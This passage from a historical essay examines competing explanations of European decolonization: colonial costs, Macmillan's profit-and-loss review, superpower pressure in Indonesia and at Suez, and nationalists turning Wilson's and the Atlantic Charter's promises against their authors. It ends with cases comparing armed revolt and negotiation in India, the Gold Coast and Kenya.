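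Defenders of the cost explanation can reply that a government short of money may value a colony more. Britain needed dollars to pay for American goods. Malaya earned them by selling rubber and tin, and the Gold Coast by selling cocoa. Both colonies belonged to the sterling area, whose members held their reserves in pounds and pooled their dollars, and both banked much of their earnings in London, so in effect they were lending to Britain. The advantage shrank as Europe recovered, and by the end of 1958 foreigners could freely exchange their pounds for dollars.

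Tighter control could also be expensive. A colonial government that had mainly kept order and collected taxes now told farmers how to terrace their fields and which cattle to slaughter. These orders gave people new reasons to resent the government, which had also promised improvements that they could demand. On this view, the attempt to profit from the colonies after 1945 helped make them unprofitable.

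This is a good reply to the claim that bankrupt governments had no choice but to leave. It is less able to explain why France kept fighting in Algeria until 1962, even though the war cost far more than the territory could plausibly return. Governments may have misjudged their prospects, or valued things that do not appear in a budget. British ministers in the early 1950s worried that giving up a position in one region would harm trade in others, and that a loss of prestige, once begun, might be impossible to stop. If the value of a colony includes prestige, almost any decision to stay can look profitable, and the theory becomes very hard to test.

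### Macmillan's profit and loss account

The British government tried to do the calculation itself. Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957, after the failure of the Suez expedition, and asked for "something like a profit and loss account for each of our Colonial possessions". He meant to weigh it against political and strategic considerations. He also wanted to know which territories would soon be ready for independence, and which would demand it so insistently that Britain could not refuse even if they were not ready.

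The blog article *Future Constitutional Development in the Colonies* (2022) is named after the review that followed and quotes the papers at length. Hyam and Louis (2000) published a two-part selection of official documents from these years, *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964*.

The seven-month review did not find that the colonies were a serious drain. Britain was spending over £50 million a year on developing them, but the colonies raised five-sixths of the development budget themselves through taxes and loans, and much of the money went on British experts and goods. They also traded heavily with Britain and kept large deposits in London. Hansard (1958) records R. A. Butler telling the Commons that the Exchequer had provided £230 million in aid over three years, or about £77 million a year, but this larger figure included help to other underdeveloped countries.

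The officials concluded that economic considerations "tend to be evenly matched" and were unlikely to decide by themselves whether a territory should become independent. This counts against the simplest version of the cost explanation, in which ministers gave up colonies because they were losing money. The evidence is strong because the officials were answering a direct question from a prime minister who was openly willing to give up unprofitable territories.

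The officials did think that Britain could suffer economically if it granted independence too early, but that it would suffer far more if it held on for selfish reasons after a country was ready. They gave Ghana and Malaya as examples of independence negotiated with goodwill. They were comparing an unwilling colony with a friendly independent state that would go on trading with Britain, not with the loss of all ties. That supports what Gartzke and Rohner say about trade. But the danger came from what the colonized might do if Britain refused them independence, so the officials' view supports the models of resistance at least as well.

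Other parts of the review show that the accounts left much unresolved. Norman Brook, the cabinet secretary, warned that Britain would gain no credit for launching "immature, unstable and impoverished units". Alan Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, at first assumed that the prime minister meant internal self-government when he said "independence". He expected only a few territories to be ready within a decade: Nigeria, the West Indies Federation, the Central African Federation and, if it joined Malaya, Singapore.

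By the end of 1967 Britain had also left Sierra Leone, Tanganyika, Uganda, Kenya, the Gambia and several other territories. Trade can hardly have changed enough in so few years to explain the difference. Changing expectations of trouble could explain it more easily, since each departure encouraged other colonies to demand independence, and colonial wars had shown what refusing might lead to.

Macmillan did little with the review for eighteen months. After winning the 1959 election, he made Iain Macleod colonial secretary, and Macleod was willing to move much faster. According to the blog article, Macmillan had probably made up his mind before he asked for the figures and wanted political cover for a decision that many Conservatives would dislike. If so, the review is better evidence of which arguments would persuade his party than of his own reasons.

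### When conquest would pay again

Gartzke and Rohner's theory does not depend on people coming to believe that conquest is wrong, so it also implies conditions under which conquest could return. Conquest would become more attractive if a few people could hold down many, because occupation would then take less labour away from the home economy. A new military advantage or machines able to patrol and police could make this possible. Conquest would also become more attractive if land or minerals grew so scarce that seizing them earned more than the same effort at home, or if the countries that owned them refused to sell.

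A state would not have to meet all of these conditions, since a large enough gain in one could make up for shortfalls in the others. A small population living on land with valuable minerals would be most at risk, because there would be much to take and few people to resist. A poor and crowded country would be safer, since an occupier would have little to collect even if the occupation were cheap.

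## The view that superpower rivalry forced the European empires out

A third country can also make a colony harder to hold. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger than any European colonial power, and both wanted allies. A people that might soon choose its own government was a potential ally, even if it had no army and little trade. A European government that fought such a people risked driving it toward Moscow. Washington was lending that government money and promising to defend it, so it could make the war harder to continue. On this view, colonized peoples needed little power of their own, as long as a superpower wanted them as allies and could put pressure on the empire.

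But superpower rivalry could also prolong colonial rule, because the colonial powers' support was valuable too. France and the Netherlands belonged to the Western alliance, and Portugal owned islands where American aircraft refuelled. A superpower had a strategic reason to press a colonial power only if it expected to gain more from the colonized people's goodwill than it would lose through the colonial power's resentment.

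Some dates also count against rivalry as a general explanation. Britain announced in February 1947 that it would leave India, three weeks before President Truman asked Congress to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, a request often taken as the start of the Cold War. Congress had promised the Philippines independence in 1934.

### Indonesia, 1945–49

Sukarno and Mohammad Hatta proclaimed the Republic of Indonesia in August 1945. The Dutch government believed it could not afford to lose the colony, which by one estimate had generated almost 14 per cent of Dutch national income before the war. Prime minister Louis Beel warned in April 1947 that the Netherlands would go bankrupt if it left. Dutch forces launched two offensives against the Republic, which the Dutch called "police actions", in July 1947 and December 1948, and captured its leaders during the second.

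The Netherlands also depended on the Marshall Plan, under which the United States was financing Western Europe's recovery. In the usual account, the Dutch gave way when Washington threatened to withhold this aid. USINDO, a society that promotes relations between the United States and Indonesia, repeats this account. It also says Washington took the Republic's side because the Republic put down a communist uprising at Madiun in East Java in 1948. This showed that the Republic would resist communism and convinced the Americans that Indonesia was fit for independence.

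There is good evidence that the Americans put pressure on the Dutch over Indonesia. On 31 March 1949 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, received the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949), Acheson recorded telling Stikker that without a settlement in Indonesia there was "no chance whatever" of Congress paying for military supplies to the Netherlands, and that economic aid was also in grave danger. Stikker replied that his government might reconsider whether to sign the North Atlantic Treaty, but Acheson did not soften his position.

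Yet Acheson's stated reason was American anger at the Dutch, not rivalry with Moscow. He said that Congress and the public thought the Dutch guilty of aggression, and that he was dealing with "hard political facts". Moral disapproval among Americans therefore explains part of the pressure that the rivalry view attributes to strategy. Rivalry still mattered, because the United States offered the treaty and the military aid that Acheson could withhold with the Soviet Union in mind. It also made Washington reluctant to withhold them. Earlier that month, Acheson (1949), in *The Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia*, had told his representative that it was important not to use military aid "as direct leverage" over Indonesia.

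Van der Eng (1988), in *Marshall Aid as a Catalyst in the Decolonization of Indonesia, 1947–49*, checked the usual account against Dutch and American archives. He found that neither the offer of Marshall aid in June 1947 nor the apparent threat to stop it in December 1948 kept the Dutch from attacking. The threat can hardly have surprised them, because days before the second offensive, Dutch political sources quoted in Papers Past's *U.S. May Reduce Aid To Netherlands Because Of Indonesian Decision* predicted that policy in Indonesia might affect the Dutch share of the aid.

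The actual penalty was also small. According to the Dutch Australian Cultural Centre's summary of van der Eng's article, Washington suspended new aid for Indonesia but not for the Netherlands, and it had already authorized $61 million of Indonesia's $64 million. The summary dates the decisive change in Dutch thinking to early 1949, when Hans Hirschfeld, an influential official, argued that the Netherlands could protect its investments without governing Indonesia if the settlement guaranteed property rights and the transfer of profits. Van der Eng concludes that American aid was a catalyst that worked alongside United Nations pressure, security worries and this new view of Dutch commercial interests.

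The Dutch transferred sovereignty in December 1949 on terms favourable to themselves. Indonesia took over substantial colonial debts and recognized Dutch commercial property, which it did not seize until 1957. The Groene Amsterdammer's *The Price of Independence* (2020) argues that the Netherlands gained more from this settlement than from the Marshall Plan. That weakens the claim that only American pressure could have persuaded the Dutch to accept it.

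### Suez, 1956

The Suez crisis shows how severely the United States could treat its closest ally when that ally attacked a weaker country whose goodwill both superpowers wanted. Egypt was already sovereign in 1956, however, so the crisis is not a case of a colony becoming independent.

Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had already benefited from the rivalry. He bought Czech arms in 1955. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State* records that Harold Macmillan, then British foreign secretary, afterward urged quick action to keep the Russians from financing the High Dam at Aswan as well. Britain and the United States offered to help pay for the dam but withdrew the offer in July 1956, and Nasser then nationalized the Suez Canal Company. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France joined the attack two days later.

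Britain's weak point was the pound. Boughton (2001), in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century*, explains that the Bank of England was spending its dollars to hold the pound at $2.80. It tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it assumed markets would take anything lower as a sign of devaluation. The danger came from people selling pounds because they expected the price to fall, even though British trade was not in deficit.

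In mid-November Macmillan, who was now chancellor of the exchequer, told the American ambassador that he hoped to borrow about $600 million against American securities that the British Treasury owned, and another $400 million or $500 million from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (Aldrich, 1956, *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State*). In practice he needed American support for both. Britain had accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, but George Humphrey, the American treasury secretary, would not help until it also complied with the United Nations' demand for withdrawal.

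On 3 December the cabinet agreed to withdraw. The next day Macmillan had to announce that the reserves had fallen below $2 billion. Humphrey then proposed that Britain draw $561 million from the IMF at once and arrange for another $739 million, a total of $1.3 billion.

President Eisenhower publicly based his opposition to the attack on the principles of the United Nations, in a statement reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*, but his government also privately considered Arab opinion. As early as July, according to CVCE's *Memorandum of a meeting held in the presence of President Eisenhower* (1956), he and his advisers feared that British military action would cause unrest in the Arab world. State Department records of the National Security Council's discussion in November show that some oil executives feared Arab countries would treat American help with Europe's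 oil supply as support for aggression. Saudi Arabia had just banned the unloading of oil bound for Britain and France.

Both sides in the war also appealed to the rivalry directly. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt*, Nasser's envoy said that Nasser had promised the Soviets no bases and had not taken up their suggestion that he request Soviet volunteers. This reassured the Americans but also reminded them that Nasser could turn to the Soviets. Macmillan (1956), in *Suez and the United States*, warned Humphrey that an economic disaster would be "a major victory for the communists", but Humphrey still waited for the withdrawal.

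Suez contributed less to the independence of the colonies that followed than it may seem. Britain had announced the date for Ghana's independence before the invasion, and had agreed early in 1956 to aim for August 1957 in Malaya. France went on fighting in Algeria until 1962. Boughton notes that speculation against the franc was not an important problem in 1956, so Washington could not have used the same threat as easily against France.

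### Indochina, the Azores and the Soviet empire

Ho Chi Minh also asked the United States for support, but Truman did not answer his letters. The Americans knew he was a communist. After China and the Soviet Union recognized his government in January 1950, the United States recognized a rival Vietnamese government that France had sponsored, and began sending aid to the French side. By 1954 the United States was paying most of the cost of France's war. It wanted to stop communism in Asia and needed French cooperation in defending Europe. In his 1953 inaugural address, Eisenhower honoured French soldiers who died in Indochina, British soldiers killed in Malaya and Americans killed in Korea.

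France left after a military defeat in 1954, despite the American funding. Vietnam was then divided, and the superpowers armed opposite sides in another war that lasted until 1975. Their rivalry probably delayed the end of French rule, and it certainly made the years afterwards more violent.

Portugal had less money and a smaller army than France, but it had the Azores, a group of Atlantic islands where the United States ran an air base. The Kennedy administration voted against Portugal over Angola at the United Nations in 1961. When the base agreement expired at the end of 1962, the Portuguese dictator, António Salazar, let the Americans stay without a secure new lease, and Washington put much less pressure on Portugal. In October 1973, Portugal let American aircraft use the base to supply Israel while other European allies refused. The Soviet Union was meanwhile arming some of the movements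 fighting Portugal in Africa. The superpowers' rivalry therefore protected Portugal from American pressure but also made its wars harder to fight, and those wars helped turn its officers against the dictatorship.

The Soviet record was no more consistent. Lenin had denounced colonialism, but in 1945 Stalin's government asked to administer Tripolitania, part of Italy's former colony of Libya. From the mid-1950s the Soviet Union gave arms and loans to non-communist governments such as Egypt's and India's, and in 1960 it proposed the first draft of what became Resolution 1514, on which the United States abstained. Yet the Soviet Union still ruled the Central Asian lands that the tsars had conquered and the Baltic states that Stalin had annexed, and it decided who could govern much of eastern Europe.

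Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising the same week that Britain and France were attacking Egypt. John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor as secretary of state, had condemned the Kremlin's "ruthless domination" of the region in a speech he drafted that October, which the National Security Archive has published. He added that the United States had never meant to provoke revolutions that superior forces would put down. The United States sympathized with the Hungarians, but it had no loan to withhold from Moscow, and sending troops would have risked nuclear war.

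### When rivalry helped the colonized

| Case | Who stood to gain | What the metropole offered Washington | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 1949 | Nationalists who had put down a communist uprising | Membership of the Atlantic alliance | Pressed the Dutch to settle |
| Egypt, 1956 | A government that both superpowers were courting | A close alliance | Withheld financial support until Britain agreed to leave |
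| Indochina, 1950–54 | A movement led by communists | Cooperation in the defence of Europe | Paid for most of the war |
| Portuguese Africa, after 1962 | Movements that included Soviet clients | An air base in the Azores | Largely tolerated Portuguese rule |

Indonesia and Indochina differed most clearly in who would have taken power. Washington could expect the Republic of Indonesia to stay out of the Soviet camp, but could not expect the same of Ho Chi Minh. Malaya fits this pattern. Britain was fighting communist guerrillas there when it granted independence in 1957 to a conservative government that wanted them defeated. Where a non-communist government could plausibly take over, fear of communism could be a reason to leave sooner.

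The Dutch and Portuguese cases suggest that the outcome also depended on what the metropole could withhold from the United States. Stikker hinted that the Netherlands might not sign the treaty, but the Dutch needed American protection at least as much as the Americans needed their signature. Portugal's airfield in the Azores was harder to replace. These are only a few cases, though, and they differ in several ways at once. Portugal might have kept American support even without the Azores, because Washington also distrusted some of the movements fighting Portuguese rule.

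American officials saw the end of empire as a problem as well as an opportunity. According to State Department records, Eisenhower's defence secretary, Charles Wilson, told a National Security Council meeting that the collapse of colonialism was among the main sources of America's problems, and that the United States had "in a way begun" it.

### Tesser on elites and great powers

The political scientist Lynn Tesser covers a much longer period, from 1770 to 1970, in *Rethinking the End of Empire*. She argues that new states came mainly from dealings between self-interested local elites and great powers. In her view, historians and social scientists have exaggerated popular nationalism. Before independence, most people identified with a religion, a locality or a social rank, and many activists wanted equal pay, imperial citizenship or more local power rather than a separate state.

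In her account, officials in the ruling countries often knew little about the places they governed, so they tended to see many kinds of unrest as nationalism. The great powers' standard response was to recognize an autonomous territory or a new state. Since they decided which states to recognize, activists had good reason to present themselves as the spokesmen of a nation. Under the resulting deal, the local elite gained office and perhaps foreign protection, which made it less dependent on its own people, while the great power could keep its influence without governing.

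This helps explain why demands for inclusion within an empire so often ended in separate states, a question that Thomas and Thompson's work raised. It gives less support to the claim that the Cold War ended the empires. Tesser told Lima (2025), in *Rethinking the End of the Empire and the Birth of the Nation*, that American and Soviet competition mattered in some colonies, but usually less than the First World War did for the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. In Asia, she puts more weight on the reconquest after 1945, when British forces stood in for defeated European powers that wanted their colonies back.

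Critics might say that people living under repression hid their wish for independence. Tesser replies that recent research gives good reason to doubt that many of them consistently thought of themselves as members of a nation. That may be right, but a farmer who refuses to pay a colonial tax makes the colony more expensive to rule, whether or not he identifies with a nation. A few organized nationalists could then use unrest that others had started for other reasons. Tesser's argument therefore explains why colonies became nation-states better than it explains why their rulers gave way.

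### Whether rivalry changed the date or only the terms

American pressure could have made a colonial power leave earlier, or it could have changed only who took over and on what conditions. In Indonesia it may have affected the terms more than the timing. In February 1949, before the sharpest American warnings, Acheson (1949) discussed a Dutch document that referred to negotiations for an unconditional transfer of sovereignty on 1 May. He wanted to hold the Dutch to it, which suggests that he did not yet trust the offer. The Dutch transferred sovereignty almost eight months after that date.

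In March the Dutch were still resisting the unconditional return of the Republic's leaders to government in their capital. American pressure seems to have had some effect on this point. In the Truman Library's *Memorandum to Mr. Rusk* (1949), written less than two weeks after Acheson's warning to Stikker, an American diplomat reported telling United Nations officials of "great progress with the Dutch". The transfer also took place about six months before the 1 July 1950 deadline in a United Nations resolution that, according to the Roosevelt Institute for American Studies' *Showdown in the East Indies*, Washington had backed. It is uncertain whether the Dutch would have waited until that deadline, or beyond it, without American pressure.

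Better evidence would be cabinet papers showing that ministers planned one date for independence, received an American or Soviet threat, and then chose an earlier date because of it. The evidence would be stronger if nothing else important, such as the state of the war or the budget, had changed in between. Van der Eng came close to this method using Dutch cabinet minutes, and found no such effect for 1947 and 1948.

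Comparing colonies could also help test this view. If rivalry brought independence forward, then among colonies of the same empire that were about equally hard to hold, those that both superpowers wanted should have become independent first. Tesser names Philip Roeder, Andreas Wimmer and Bridget Coggins among the scholars who have compared many new states and found that powerful states' preferences mattered, along with nationalist mobilization, earlier autonomy and the weakening of empires by war. But she objects to treating each new state as a separate case, because states tended to appear in waves. For example, Ghana's independence changed what people in Nigeria expected, so the two countries' independence dates are not separate pieces of evidence.

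Superpower rivalry's clearest effect on the date of a country's independence may have been to delay Namibia's. In 1978 the United Nations Security Council approved a plan for the independence of Namibia, which South Africa was still occupying. From 1981 the United States openly tied South Africa's withdrawal to the departure of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola. The governments involved agreed to both in December 1988, and Namibia became independent in March 1990. South Africa had its own reasons for staying, so the American condition probably does not account for the whole delay.

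## The view that colonized peoples turned the great powers' promises against them

A fourth explanation of decolonization holds that colonized peoples used the great powers' own promises against them. Governments fighting the two world wars needed soldiers, loans and allies, and to get them they described their cause as the freedom of peoples. Most colonized peoples had no airfield to bargain with, but they could quote these promises, which the speakers had mostly meant for someone else, and make it damaging for rulers to contradict themselves. On this view, colonized peoples neither received a finished norm from Europe nor simply overpowered their rulers.

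### How an argument can coerce

Krebs and Jackson (2007), in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, propose that speeches work by rhetorical coercion, which means leaving an opponent without a reply that its audience will accept. Political scientists who think that speeches matter have often assumed that they work by persuasion, an assumption Krebs and Jackson find troublesome both as theory and as a method of research.

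Their model has three parties: a claimant, an opponent and a public. The claimant describes the situation and makes a demand that is supposed to follow from the description. The opponent can reject the description, or accept it and deny that the demand follows. Either reply works if the public tolerates it, but if the public tolerates neither, the opponent must concede or lose support.

Suppose a prime minister has told the world his country is fighting for the right of peoples to choose their own rulers. A newspaper editor in one of his colonies answers that his readers are a people too. The prime minister could withdraw the promise, but he made it to win support he still needs. He could deny that the readers are a people, say they are not ready yet, or explain that he was talking about somewhere else. If none of these answers satisfies the voters and allies he depends on, he has to make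 some concession, even if he has not changed his mind about whether the colony is fit to govern itself.

Rhetorical coercion is therefore a form of leverage. Like the publicity campaigns Thomas and Thompson describe, it works only if some audience objects to what it hears.

Woodrow Wilson's record on American race relations illustrates how much a leader's conduct can depend on his audience. In November 1914 the black journalist William Monroe Trotter came to the White House to protest against segregation in federal offices. Wilson told him that it would take generations to settle whether black workers could match white ones. When Trotter warned that the policy would lose him black votes, Wilson told him to leave. By 1918 Wilson was presenting America as a model to the world. In *The Wilsonian Moment*, Manela (2007) thinks this helps explain why Wilson then denounced lynching and came to support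 votes for women. He recommended women's suffrage to the Senate partly on the grounds that it would help keep the trust of ordinary people abroad. But denouncing lynching demanded little of him, and he did not end the segregation Trotter had protested against.

### The appeals of 1919

In January 1917 Wilson told the Senate that nobody had a right to hand peoples about "from sovereignty to sovereignty as if they were property". In February 1918 he began calling this principle self-determination, a term Lenin and Trotsky had used before him. He was thinking mainly of Europe, and his example in 1917 was Poland. He expected other peoples to reach self-government too, but slowly, under the supervision of a "civilized" power. He had once thought this might take three or four generations in the Philippines.

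Wilson stated the principle of self-determination in universal terms, and American wartime propaganda spread it around the world. His secretary of state, Robert Lansing, thought it dangerous to put such ideas into the minds of "certain races". Hundreds of petitions reached the American delegation at the Paris peace conference, and most got no further than Wilson's private secretary. One came from a 28-year-old kitchen assistant later known as Ho Chi Minh. He received no answer, and within about a year he had turned to Bolshevism.

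Manela studies petitioners from Egypt, India, China and Korea. He argues that they borrowed Wilson's language partly because they liked it but mainly because they expected it to work.

Britain had declared Egypt a protectorate in 1914. Saad Zaghlul, who had spent years working within the British-run political system, formed a delegation to argue for independence at the conference. When he ignored a warning to stop campaigning, British troops arrested him on 8 March 1919 and deported him to Malta. Protests spread across the country, and about 800 Egyptians and 60 British soldiers and civilians died that spring. Telegrams poured into the American legation in Cairo, many of them citing the Fourteen Points, Wilson's peace programme of January 1918.

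In April the British let Zaghlul travel to Paris but made sure he would fail there. The United States had not yet recognized the protectorate. Arthur Balfour, the foreign secretary, warned the Americans that extremists in Egypt were claiming Wilson's support for a holy war. He also blamed Bolshevik agents, but Manela finds no trace of any. The British reportedly asked for recognition at breakfast and had Wilson's agreement by lunch. Wilson's announcement expressed sympathy with the Egyptians' wish for more self-government but deplored their violence. Before it appeared in Egypt, the American consul general, apparently somewhat concerned about what Egyptians thought of the United States, softened "deplore" to "view with regret" and removed a reference to anarchy.

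Koreans compared Japanese rule to the German occupation of Belgium and asked for similar redress. This was a good argument, because the Allies had condemned that occupation so strongly. But Japan was one of the Allies, and it kept Korea until it lost the Second World War. The Indian National Congress also chose delegates, but the conference refused to admit them.

China was already a sovereign state and sent an official delegation, but it did little better. It asked for the former German territory in Shandong, but the conference gave this to Japan, after rejecting Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause. Japan promised to return Shandong soon and did so under American pressure at the time of the Washington naval conference of 1921–22.

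These appeals failed because the rulers still had replies their audience would accept. The most important audience was Wilson, who needed Britain, France and Japan for the European settlement and for his League of Nations. He said the conference had enough to do and the League would hear such claims in due time. He also treated Egyptian violence as a reason to wait, although it had broken out after the British arrested the men who wanted to argue their case peacefully. The petitioners had no way to make him suffer for his inconsistency, even when they could show it.

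Yet the movements did not go back to where they had started. Zaghlul's delegation became the Wafd, the party that dominated Egyptian politics for nearly three decades. Britain conceded limited independence to Egypt in 1922, which nationalists thought inadequate. The Indian National Congress, a moderate body before the war, adopted complete independence as its goal in 1929. Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese nationalist leader, said that Wilson's proposals, "once set forth, could not be recalled".

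Manela concludes that 1919 began the process that made the self-governing nation-state the only legitimate form of government everywhere. This is a large effect to attribute to the events of one spring. The British concession to Egypt followed a revolt as well as an appeal, so it is hard to credit the appeal alone. Manela also chose four societies that had long histories as political units and already had Western-educated elites, which makes his conclusion less secure for places such as West Africa. He stresses that Wilson's words carried weight because people thought Wilson was the most powerful leader in the world. Once Wilson had failed and the Soviet state looked secure, Lenin's influence in the colonies began to overtake his.

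### The Atlantic Charter, 1941–45

In August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of aims for the postwar world. In its third article they promised to respect "the right of all peoples to choose the form of government" under which they would live, and said they wished to see self-government restored to those who had lost it by force. The word "restored" suggests countries such as Poland and Norway, which had been independent until the Germans invaded, but it could also apply to Burma, which had been a kingdom until the British conquered it.

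Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and a senior minister in Churchill's coalition, told West African students in London that same month that the freedom Britain was fighting for was meant for all races. But Churchill told the House of Commons on 9 September that he and Roosevelt had been thinking primarily of the European nations under Nazi rule, and that the progress of self-government within the British Empire was "quite a separate problem". In terms of Krebs and Jackson's model, he accepted the principle but denied that the colonies' demand followed from it.

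Churchill had said that Britain's existing declarations on colonial policy covered the matter, but when the Colonial Office collected them, they turned out to be few and vague. In February 1942 Roosevelt said publicly that the Charter applied to the whole world. Churchill could hardly accuse him of misreading it, since Roosevelt was its other author and Britain could not win the war without the United States. In July 1943 the colonial secretary, Oliver Stanley, told the Commons that Britain was pledged to guide colonial peoples along the road to self-government within the Empire, but he gave no dates.

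In 1943 Nnamdi Azikiwe, a Nigerian newspaper editor who later became his country's first president, came to London with a group of West African journalists and submitted a memorandum entitled *The Atlantic Charter and British West Africa*. It called for ten years of representative government followed by five of full responsible government, which would have made the colonies self-governing in about 1958. The British government did not accept this timetable, but the Gold Coast became independent in 1957 and Nigeria in 1960. Azikiwe had judged the pace of change better than the Colonial Office, though his memorandum did not necessarily determine it.

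The African National Congress tried the same method in South Africa. In *Africans' Claims in South Africa* (1943), its committee went through the Atlantic Charter point by point and explained what each would require there. Jan Smuts, the prime minister, replied through his secretary that the committee was stretching the Charter's meaning. South Africa had formally endorsed the Charter, but Smuts answered to an overwhelmingly white electorate, so he could safely dismiss the claims.

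Hundreds of thousands of Indians and Africans fought for the Allies. Klose suggests in *Decolonization and Revolution* that nationalist leaders stayed loyal partly because they hoped an Allied victory would bring a peace based on the Charter. In October 1945 the Fifth Pan-African Congress, meeting in Manchester, cited the Allies' principles and demanded an immediate end to colonial rule. The delegates also warned that Africans might have to use force as a last resort if the West kept ruling by force.

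### What had changed since 1919

Wilson had also spoken of every people, so the Charter's wording does not explain why the appeal gained ground the second time. A serving British prime minister had put his name to the Charter, which may have helped, but Lloyd George had endorsed self-determination before Wilson did, and this had not helped the Egyptians. Colonial soldiers' service does not explain the difference either, because Indians and Africans had also fought in the First World War and asked for political concessions in return.

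A better explanation is that Britain had become more vulnerable. Japan occupied almost all of Europe's colonies in Southeast Asia between December 1941 and April 1942, including the British base at Singapore. The Allies then relied much more on Africa for troops and raw materials, which made African discontent more dangerous. Britain also depended on American money, and the United States stayed involved abroad after the war, unlike in 1920, when the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles and kept the country out of the League.

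The claimants were also better organized. In 1919 many had to form a delegation from scratch. By 1941 the Indian National Congress had spent two decades organizing mass resistance, and India became independent within six years of the Charter. Some of this organization grew out of the 1919 effort, so its failure probably helped later claims succeed.

This evidence suggests that leverage mattered more than slow persuasion, at least for the rulers themselves. If they had gradually come to believe their own promises, those who had endorsed the Charter should have been readier to leave. The Dutch government in exile and the Free French both endorsed it in September 1941, and both went to war after 1945 to recover colonies in Asia. Klose notes that Britain and France still thought their empires made them equals of the new superpowers. Portugal, which stayed neutral and made no such promise, did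 leave last, but its dictatorship may explain that. A promise seems to have restrained a government only when someone with power over that government was prepared to insist on it.

Slow persuasion may explain more about how the audience changed. Wilson in 1919 and Stanley in 1943 both said, in effect, that self-government would come eventually. This was enough in 1919, but by the 1950s fewer people would accept it without a date. Some of those who wanted a date had probably come to think that colonized peoples were already fit to govern themselves, or that fitness was irrelevant, which would be a moral change. Others had a strategic interest in pressing the question.

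### Getachew on remaking self-determination

In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that Wilson never promised universal freedom, and she disputes the idea that colonized peoples held the West to such a promise. Wilson and Smuts, who helped design the League, fitted self-determination into a racial hierarchy in which some peoples would have to earn it under supervision. On her account, Wilson was not a hypocrite, and anti-colonial leaders had to turn his principle into something he had not intended.

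Wilson's views on the Philippines support Getachew, since he thought consent meant something different in practice for Filipinos than it had for the American colonists. But in February 1916 he declared that the American flag stood for free self-government "no matter what the race involved". In public, at least, he had said enough for others to show that he contradicted himself. She is more clearly right about what happened next, because Wilson had not offered a right that held immediately and regardless of a people's supposed readiness.

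She follows a group of mostly English-speaking leaders from Africa and the Caribbean, among them Azikiwe, Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Eric Williams of Trinidad and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania. They saw empire as a worldwide system of domination, in which a country could have its own flag and still depend on foreign buyers, lenders and armies, so they wanted more than independence. They worked to establish self-determination as a right at the United Nations, and some of them tried to build federations in Africa and the Caribbean large enough to bargain with rich countries. In the 1970s they joined leaders of other poor countries in demanding a New International Economic Order, with better prices for raw materials and more control over foreign companies.

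One objection is that these leaders' ambitions were not typical. Jamaicans voted in 1961 to leave the West Indies Federation, which dissolved the next year. In 1963 most African governments rejected Nkrumah's plan for a continental union and founded a looser organization that protected each state's sovereignty. Most governments preferred to keep the sovereignty they had just won when a more equal world order required them to share power with their neighbours. Nkrumah's government also imprisoned opponents without trial while he sought equality among states.

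The General Assembly adopted the declaration on a New International Economic Order in May 1974, but the rich countries largely ignored it. Oil exporters had raised their prices sharply the year before, and producers of coffee, copper and bauxite hoped to do the same. Few could, because their customers had other suppliers or could manage with less.

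## Whether armed revolt won more than negotiation

Armed revolt and negotiation are hard to compare because colonized peoples who could bargain seldom needed to fight. Nkrumah, Azikiwe, Williams and Nyerere led their countries to independence without a war. Algerians, Angolans and Mozambicans fought for years and seem at first to have gained only what others gained by bargaining. It helps to ask what the people of each colony could withhold from their rulers or inflict on them, and what finally persuaded those rulers to leave.

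### India and the Gold Coast

Britain governed nearly 400 million people in India through about a thousand elite civil servants, roughly half of them Indian by the 1940s. Indians could therefore do the government serious harm by resigning, refusing to pay taxes and ignoring officials, as the Indian National Congress urged them to do in several campaigns from 1920. Each time, the government arrested the leaders and recovered. When Congress demanded in August 1942 that Britain leave at once, crowds tore up railway track and cut telegraph lines, but the army used dozens of battalions and regained control of most areas within weeks.

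Noncooperation made India more expensive to govern while the war was draining the resources Britain needed to govern it, though it did not remove the British on its own. In March 1942, with Japanese forces advancing through Burma, British ministers offered India self-government after the war and the right to leave the Commonwealth. By 1946 the viceroy, Lord Wavell, was warning London that he could keep control for only about another eighteen months. Britain also had a successor it could deal with. According to a blog post from Cambridge University Press, an English-speaking middle class in India had lobbied for elections since the nineteenth century, which gave its parties long electoral experience before independence.

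In the Gold Coast, people boycotted imported goods early in 1948. Police shot and killed three former soldiers during a march to the governor's residence, and more than twenty people died in the riots that followed. A commission of inquiry recommended constitutional reform. Nkrumah called a general strike in January 1950, and the government imprisoned him, but his party won the February 1951 election while he was still in jail. The governor, Sir Charles Arden-Clarke, released him and invited him to lead the government's business in the new assembly.

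From then on each man needed the other. Nkrumah could bring back the strikes, and Arden-Clarke could suspend the constitution, but both would have lost by it. Britain would also have risked the dollars that Gold Coast cocoa earned. The settlement left out some of the colony's people. The National Liberation Movement, a party based among the Asante, feared that Nkrumah would become a dictator and victimize the Asante. Cooper, in *Africa since 1940*, writes that the British "pretended to referee the contest" but did not make minority rights a priority. Britain wanted a government that could take over, and protecting minorities would have slowed the handover.

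### Kenya

Kenya's settlers were few, but they had much of the best land. According to Bogdanor's *Iain Macleod and Decolonisation* (2012), the governor in 1948 thought independence there about as likely as a "Red Indian Republic" in the United States. The Mau Mau revolt, mainly among the Kikuyu people, led Britain to declare a state of emergency in October 1952. British forces and their African allies had defeated the rebels by the end of 1956. They killed more than 11,000 rebels by the official count, hanged over a thousand people and detained tens of thousands without trial.

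Kenya became independent seven years later under Jomo Kenyatta, whom the British had imprisoned as the leader of the revolt. The defeated rebels could no longer do Britain much harm, but Britain could now see what it would take to keep control. Bogdanor argues that only emergency powers, meaning rule by decree and detention without trial, could have delayed African independence.

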